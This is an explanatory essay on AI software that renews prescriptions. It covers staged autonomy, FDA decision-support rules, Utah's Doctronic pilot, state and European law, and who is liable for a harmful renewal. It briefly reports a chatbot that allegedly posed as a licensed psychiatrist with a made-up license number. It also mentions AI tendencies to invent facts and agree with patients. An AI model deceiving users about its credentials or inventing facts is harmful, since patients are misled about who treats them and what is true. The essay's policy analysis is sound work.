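Software that makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 cases would have a 37% chance of getting through the first 1,000 cases without one, but only a 5% chance of getting through the next 3,000. Software with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 90% chance of passing the first test and a 74% chance of passing the second. The plan would therefore delay some good software, which is a real drawback for patients who are waiting for it.

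The criteria for returning to clinician review are weaker. Suppose the software handles 10,000 renewals a year and doctors check 1,000. If its error rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding two or more errors in the year's sample would be only 26%. At 5 in 1,000, it would be 96%. Because the sample could easily miss a tenfold increase in errors, the clinic would also need reports from pharmacists and data on hospital admissions.

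Staged autonomy works well for deliberate widening of what is delegated, because someone must decide what evidence is enough before knowing the results. It does less about unannounced widening, since doctors can stop paying attention while the official stage still requires them to review each decision before it takes effect. Planting errors in the AI's output helps detect this. Officials can also change the criteria partway through. Utah made Doctronic's criteria stricter, but a state under pressure could loosen them just as easily, so officials should publish their reasons for any change.

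Returning to full review also requires enough doctors to do it. At three minutes each, reviewing 10,000 renewals a year takes 500 hours, while reviewing a 10% sample takes 50. If a company has cut its staff to match the sample and then returns to full review immediately, its remaining doctors will have to approve prescriptions almost without reading them. The agreement should therefore require the company either to keep enough doctors on call to take over or to pause new renewals and give patients a short supply while they contact their usual clinic.

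## Who may authorize software to decide, and who answers for its mistakes?

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states license the people who practice medicine. Software that prescribes fits neither system well. A company would normally need the FDA's permission to sell it as a device, and the software would need a license to act as a practitioner, which states issue only to people. Zach Boyd of Utah's AI office has said such products may be devices "purporting to practice medicine", according to Becker's Hospital Review. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of medical practice, which would leave its regulation to the states. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

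### Advice that a clinician can check

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support from the rules for medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns from sensors, such as a continuous glucose monitor.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
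- It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The same vaccine software can be exempt or regulated, depending on whom it advises. The FDA lists immunization reminders for clinicians as an example of exempt software. If the software advises the patient instead, it is a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Pharmacists count as professionals, so software that advises a pharmacist about flu shots could be exempt. But if the pharmacist only gives the injection and leaves the decision to the software, the exemption no longer applies.

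The exemption's fourth condition depends on how the maker intends people to use the software. A doctor who approves each recommendation in four seconds is relying on the software almost completely, but that alone doesn't make it a device. The exemption therefore does little to prevent unannounced delegation, in which doctors stop checking the recommendations.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It applies the same policy to some software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, the first step in deciding whether to prescribe a statin. It still regulates software that predicts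 an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA also removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition, according to the National Law Review. Urgency still matters under the fourth condition, because a doctor in a hurry can't review much.

In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley calls these updates incremental. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), Goodman and Morgan expect that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA vetting before will now reach clinics without it. Both could be right, since a small change in the guidance can affect many products.

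Software that acts alone can't meet the third and fourth conditions, because no professional receives its recommendation or reviews the basis for it. As long as Doctronic's doctors approve every renewal, the company could argue that its AI only advises them. It couldn't make that argument about phase 2, when the prescription goes out before a doctor reviews it.

### The FDA's position on Utah

So far the FDA has stayed out. In January 2026 it declined to comment on Doctronic's pilot and said the issue fell outside its purview, according to Becker's. By July it planned a hands-off approach to AI prescribing tools for now, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. A spokesperson said then that the agency had authorized no AI chatbots. (UpDoc's insulin app, which the FDA had already cleared, converses with patients, but the agency's public documents don't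 mention a language model.)

The January answer is hard to reconcile with the FDA's guidance. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that Doctronic's software is a device under that guidance. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually require the company to comply. A company that relies on the FDA's restraint is taking a risk, because Utah can't waive federal law.

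Federal law also requires that a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238) would let AI count as such a practitioner if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the product. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. It was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier version failed, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

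The bill would require more than Utah does, although it sounds permissive. Doctronic would meet only one of the bill's two conditions, because it has Utah's agreement but no known FDA authorization. Bressman takes the pending bill as a sign that the law is unsettled at best. The sponsors call the bill a clarification, so each side can claim that existing law supports its position.

### What the states permit and forbid

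Utah's agreements are narrower than a license. According to Holland & Knight, they don't change the standard of care or protect anyone from a patient's lawsuit, and the state can still penalize a company for anything it does outside the agreed terms.

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, the Associated Press reports. Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have proposed permanent licensing systems for AI that diagnoses or prescribes without human supervision. These bills would require audits, according to PYMNTS.

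California has taken the opposite approach. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed natural person may practice medicine there, which includes diagnosing and treating patients. From 1 January 2027, a new law, AB 1979, will bar health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function reserved by law for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. A California clinic could still use a statin algorithm like Mass General Brigham's if pharmacists prescribed the drugs, but it couldn't have the algorithm instruct the navigators to prescribe them.

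California's law may reach further than its supporters intended. Clinics already use FDA-authorized software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. If telling a patient that she has more than mild retinopathy is a diagnosis, the software is arguably doing a doctor's job on its own. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) lists exceptions for scheduling, reminders and trainees, none of which would cover eye screening. California's regulators should decide whether the law applies to this software before clinics switch off a tool that finds disease in people who would otherwise go unexamined.

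AB 1979 is weaker on decision support. An April version, which the Medical Board of California also analyzed, would have barred any clinical decision based solely on software's output and required professionals to exercise independent judgment when approving a decision. The later text requires clinics to take reasonable steps so that professionals retain the *ability* to exercise that judgment, but a doctor with 40 approvals waiting may not use it.

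Other states have focused on software that poses as a professional or a therapist. Oregon bars nonhuman entities from using nursing titles. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint against Character Technologies over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up license number. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls this the first such action by a state medical board, and counts seven states that have banned or restricted AI therapy chatbots. The firm also warns that human review may give a company little legal protection if the review is nominal, comes too late or can't change the recommendation.

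These differences cause problems when patients cross state lines. A Utah patient whose prescription an AI has renewed might run out of pills while on holiday in Oregon. According to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, it is unclear whether a pharmacy in another state may treat such a renewal as valid. A cautious pharmacist would probably call a human prescriber.

The federal government could override some of these state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a uniform national policy. According to Quarles, Utah's pilot appears to conflict with the order because it adds to the differences between states. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests the pilot may fit the order's aim of promoting innovation. California's ban seems a more natural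 target. But the order doesn't repeal any state's power over medical practice, and until a court or Congress intervenes, companies have to follow both state and federal law.

### Licensing software as if it were a clinician

Bressman thinks device rules suit a product with one narrow task, such as reading CT scans, because testers can measure its performance on that task. A language model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel the patient, which is closer to what a clinician does. Bressman would therefore license AI much as states license clinicians, with competence tests before use and continued monitoring afterwards. A national body would set the standards.

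The model for licensing AI is the history of American medicine. In the nineteenth century, unevenly trained practitioners sold dubious treatments, and the states responded with licensing. After the Flexner Report exposed the poor state of many medical schools in 1910, the profession agreed on common requirements. Bressman sees Utah's approach, in which each company proposes its own benchmarks and persuades officials to accept them, as a return to the earlier disorder. Passing a medical exam wouldn't be enough for an AI to get a license. It would also have to be tested for weaknesses that exams miss, such as inventing facts, tending to agree with the patient, and giving different answers from one run to the next.

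Bressman is right that common tests are needed. Two companies that renew the same drugs in Utah should not face different standards because they negotiated different contracts. But a medical license is broad. It lets a dermatologist treat heart failure, and we rely on training, professional norms and fear of losing the license to stop her. Software that is excellent at renewing prescriptions may be poor at noticing heart failure, so its license should name the task, the drugs and the patients. It should also name the version, because an AI agent approved in January could work quite differently by July, as James Hennessy, a lawyer quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), points out.

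A license that narrow resembles a device clearance with better monitoring. The FDA's existing process may be good enough for software that applies vaccine rules or sets insulin doses. The case for a new process is strongest for language models that interview patients, because no fixed set of test cases can cover everything patients might tell them.

Michelle Mello's analysis of the Utah pilot, published in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026, is more favorable. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it describes the pilot as a measured step with meaningful safeguards. It credits Utah with requiring early review by doctors and escalation of complex cases, and with limiting what Doctronic can do with patients' data. It criticizes the pilot for launching with little evidence and no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing the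 company's own results. Utah has since partly addressed this criticism by publishing some results and beginning an independent review. Another concern was that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU has no exemption like the American one. In 2017 its Court of Justice ruled that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though a doctor decides what to prescribe. The FDA lists interaction warnings to professionals as an example of exempt software. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The strictest class includes software that informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm if wrong, as well as automated defibrillators and closed-loop systems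 that both measure and treat.

A certificate lets a company sell the software but doesn't authorize the software to prescribe. Member states decide who may prescribe, and EU law on cross-border care defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession. A renewal that only an AI had authorized would not meet that definition.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes most AI medical devices. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each medical decision, so software whose decisions are checked afterwards might comply if a person could really intervene. These requirements were to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone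 them to 2 August 2028. Software that only applies rules written by people may fall outside the Act, though it can still be a medical device.

Data protection law is the more immediate obstacle. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. A decision to start or refuse a drug probably meets that test. Because the software uses health data, it would generally need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the decision for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. A patient who consents can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

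A doctor's token signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a clinic whose doctors approve nearly everything on a screen might be making automated decisions without acknowledging it. The court's test is better than the FDA's fourth condition because it depends on how people use the output.

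Since February 2026, UK data rules have given companies more freedom to automate decisions, but decisions that rely on health data still face limits much like the EU's. A decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. UK medicines law reserves prescribing to doctors and other listed professionals, so an AI couldn't renew a prescription for blood pressure pills unless that law changed. The rules for patient group directions, under which nurses and pharmacists give many vaccines, would have to change too.

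The UK's device rules are older than the EU's and let the makers of some software certify it themselves. The MHRA plans stricter rules, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. Under the current rules, software in England can rule out skin cancer, where a mistake could be fatal, but it can't renew a prescription for an allergy tablet. Officials should compare the risks of these decisions, not just classify them as diagnoses or prescriptions.

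### One wrong renewal

Suppose a 72-year-old man takes lisinopril and spironolactone, both of which can raise potassium. His kidney function has worsened since his last blood test, but he feels well. An AI interviews him and renews his spironolactone for 90 days without asking for a recent potassium result. Three weeks later he collapses with a dangerous heart rhythm and needs intensive care. Whom can he sue?

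#### The developer

He could claim malpractice, but he would have to show that his care fell below what a reasonable professional would provide and that this caused his injury. The company would reply that many doctors renew spironolactone without a recent test. If that is true, a bad habit among doctors could protect the company whose AI copied it, and it would also raise the rate at which the AI agrees with doctors.

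He could also claim that the software was a defective product. That claim might be stronger, because it would depend on whether a safer design was available, and a rule requiring a potassium test within the past few months is cheap and easy to program. But American courts haven't agreed on whether software counts as a product. If it does, a developer that has avoided the FDA gains no protection in court, because only the most demanding form of FDA approval blocks many such claims.

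Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability, but courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medical care. The company has also bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's. If a court upheld the disclaimer, however, the insurer might have nothing to pay.

Insurance is valuable because a young company may not have the money to compensate a badly injured patient. It can also discourage carelessness, since an insurer that expects many claims will raise the price or refuse cover. If payments for serious injuries averaged $500,000, one payment in every 125,000 renewals would use up all the revenue from a $4 renewal fee. A safe system could stay well below that rate, but nobody yet has the data to know whether Doctronic's would.

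#### The supervising doctor

The patient's claim against the doctor depends on how far the pilot has advanced.

| Phase | What the doctor did | The patient's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved the renewal in advance | Strong, if the notes showed that there was no recent test |
| 2 | Reviewed it after a week and let it stand | Possible, because there were still two weeks in which to stop the drug |
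| 3 | Never saw it | Weak, unless the doctor had approved unsafe rules for the AI |

In Nolla's acne pilot, each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, according to HealthDay. The name gives a pharmacist someone to call, but it also gives an injured patient's lawyer someone to sue. Prescribers already fear that they will be blamed by default.

Developers can encourage that outcome by arguing that the doctor should have caught the mistake. A "superseding cause" is a later event that breaks the legal link between the original fault and the harm. A California bill, AB 2575, would have stopped anyone who develops, selects or deploys clinical AI from claiming that a professional's failure to override it was a superseding cause (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop*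 (2026) reports that his objections included an impractical standard of evidence and the labor commissioner's lack of medical expertise.

The bill's liability clause is worth trying again. A company that sells software on the promise that it needs almost no checking shouldn't be able to argue in court that the doctor should have checked it. Doctors should still answer for ignoring an obvious danger, and the clause would have allowed that, because it removed one defense from the companies without giving doctors immunity. California already bars defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI caused the harm autonomously.

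#### The health system and the pharmacist

Doctronic both makes the AI and runs the telehealth service, so this patient has no hospital to sue. If a hospital had bought the software, he could argue that the hospital chose it carelessly, failed to monitor it or gave doctors too little time to review its output. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, conclude that California has decided to hold hospitals and clinics responsible, along with developers, for AI used in patient care. That seems fair, because a hospital can track its own patients' outcomes and switch the software off.

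The pharmacist is the last person who could have stopped the renewal. Pharmacy software would normally flag the combination of lisinopril and spironolactone, and a pharmacist who ignored a serious warning could share the blame. But many patients take both drugs safely with regular tests, and the pharmacist usually can't see the results. Quarles asks how a pharmacist's duty to question prescriptions applies when an AI made the decision. If pharmacists must check AI renewals more closely than doctors' renewals, the pilot will have moved work from doctors to pharmacists, probably without paying for it.

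Hennessy told Managed Healthcare Executive that there isn't enough case law yet to predict how courts will divide responsibility between the AI's maker and the people who use it. The patient could sue everyone and wait years while they blame one another. It would be better if Utah's agreements required the company to compensate patients for serious errors first and recover the money from others later. The company is also the one that can fix the fault for every other patient on spironolactone.

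### Must a person answer for each decision?

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that responsibility can't be sorted out afterwards in this way. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Good care also often departs from the guideline because of the patient's other illnesses or goals, and someone has to answer for that decision.

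They also think accountability changes how a doctor decides. A doctor who must answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again will consider how to keep their trust if things go badly. A lawsuit against a company three years later can't put that care into the original decision.

The main reply is that institutions can be accountable too. When a hospital laboratory reports a wrong potassium level because of a faulty machine, the hospital answers for the error, and nobody insists that a doctor should have vouched for each result. An institution can pay more than an individual can, and it can correct the fault in every case at once. It can also lose its permission to operate, so the company that runs an AI can be penalized even though the AI itself can't.

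This reply works only if the penalties reach the people who make the choices. A company can treat compensation as a business cost, or go bankrupt and leave patients with nothing. Its managers may have left by the time a slow harm is discovered. Some individuals must therefore be accountable as well as the institution, such as a named clinician who answers for the software as a physician answers for a standing order.

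Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. Much of today's review doesn't meet that condition. A remote doctor who approves renewals all afternoon for patients she will never meet has a stake, since she could be sued, but she barely reasons about each case and has no relationship to protect. By their standard, her signature doesn't provide the accountability they want. Their argument is best read as a reason to keep doctors in decisions that require departing from the rule, and it gives much less reason to have them countersign decisions that follow it.

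### Should a yes and a no have different rules?

Health insurers, unlike clinics, face a rule against letting AI alone refuse care. In California, AI can't make the final decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, according to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*, but the law leaves room for software to approve it. Washington state has a similar restriction on denials. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, follows the same principle. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some knee operations for arthritis, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. This makes sense for insurance because wrongly refusing a request can leave a patient without treatment, while wrongly approving one mostly costs the insurer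 money. The companies in WISeR also have a financial incentive to refuse requests, since they earn a share of the spending they avert.

Wrongly approving a treatment can injure the patient, so software can't have unlimited authority to approve. Wrongly clearing someone for a live vaccine, for example, may be far more dangerous than wrongly turning them away. Companies can also have a financial incentive to approve. Doctronic charges for prescription renewals, so a regulator should examine the renewals it grants more closely than those it refuses.

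When software refuses care rather than payment, the patient may not know. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay gets a letter and can appeal, but if software leaves someone off a list for statins without telling them, they have nothing to appeal. The people TACTiC's app turned away could still ask their own doctor for a statin. An unchecked refusal would be much harder to accept if the software were their only route to treatment.

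Approvals and refusals should therefore have different rules, though not the insurers' rules. Before software approves a treatment, it should have to rule out contraindications using reliable records or clear answers. When it refuses one, it should have to tell the patient why and offer a clinician who can overrule it, soon enough that nobody runs out of a drug such as apixaban while waiting.
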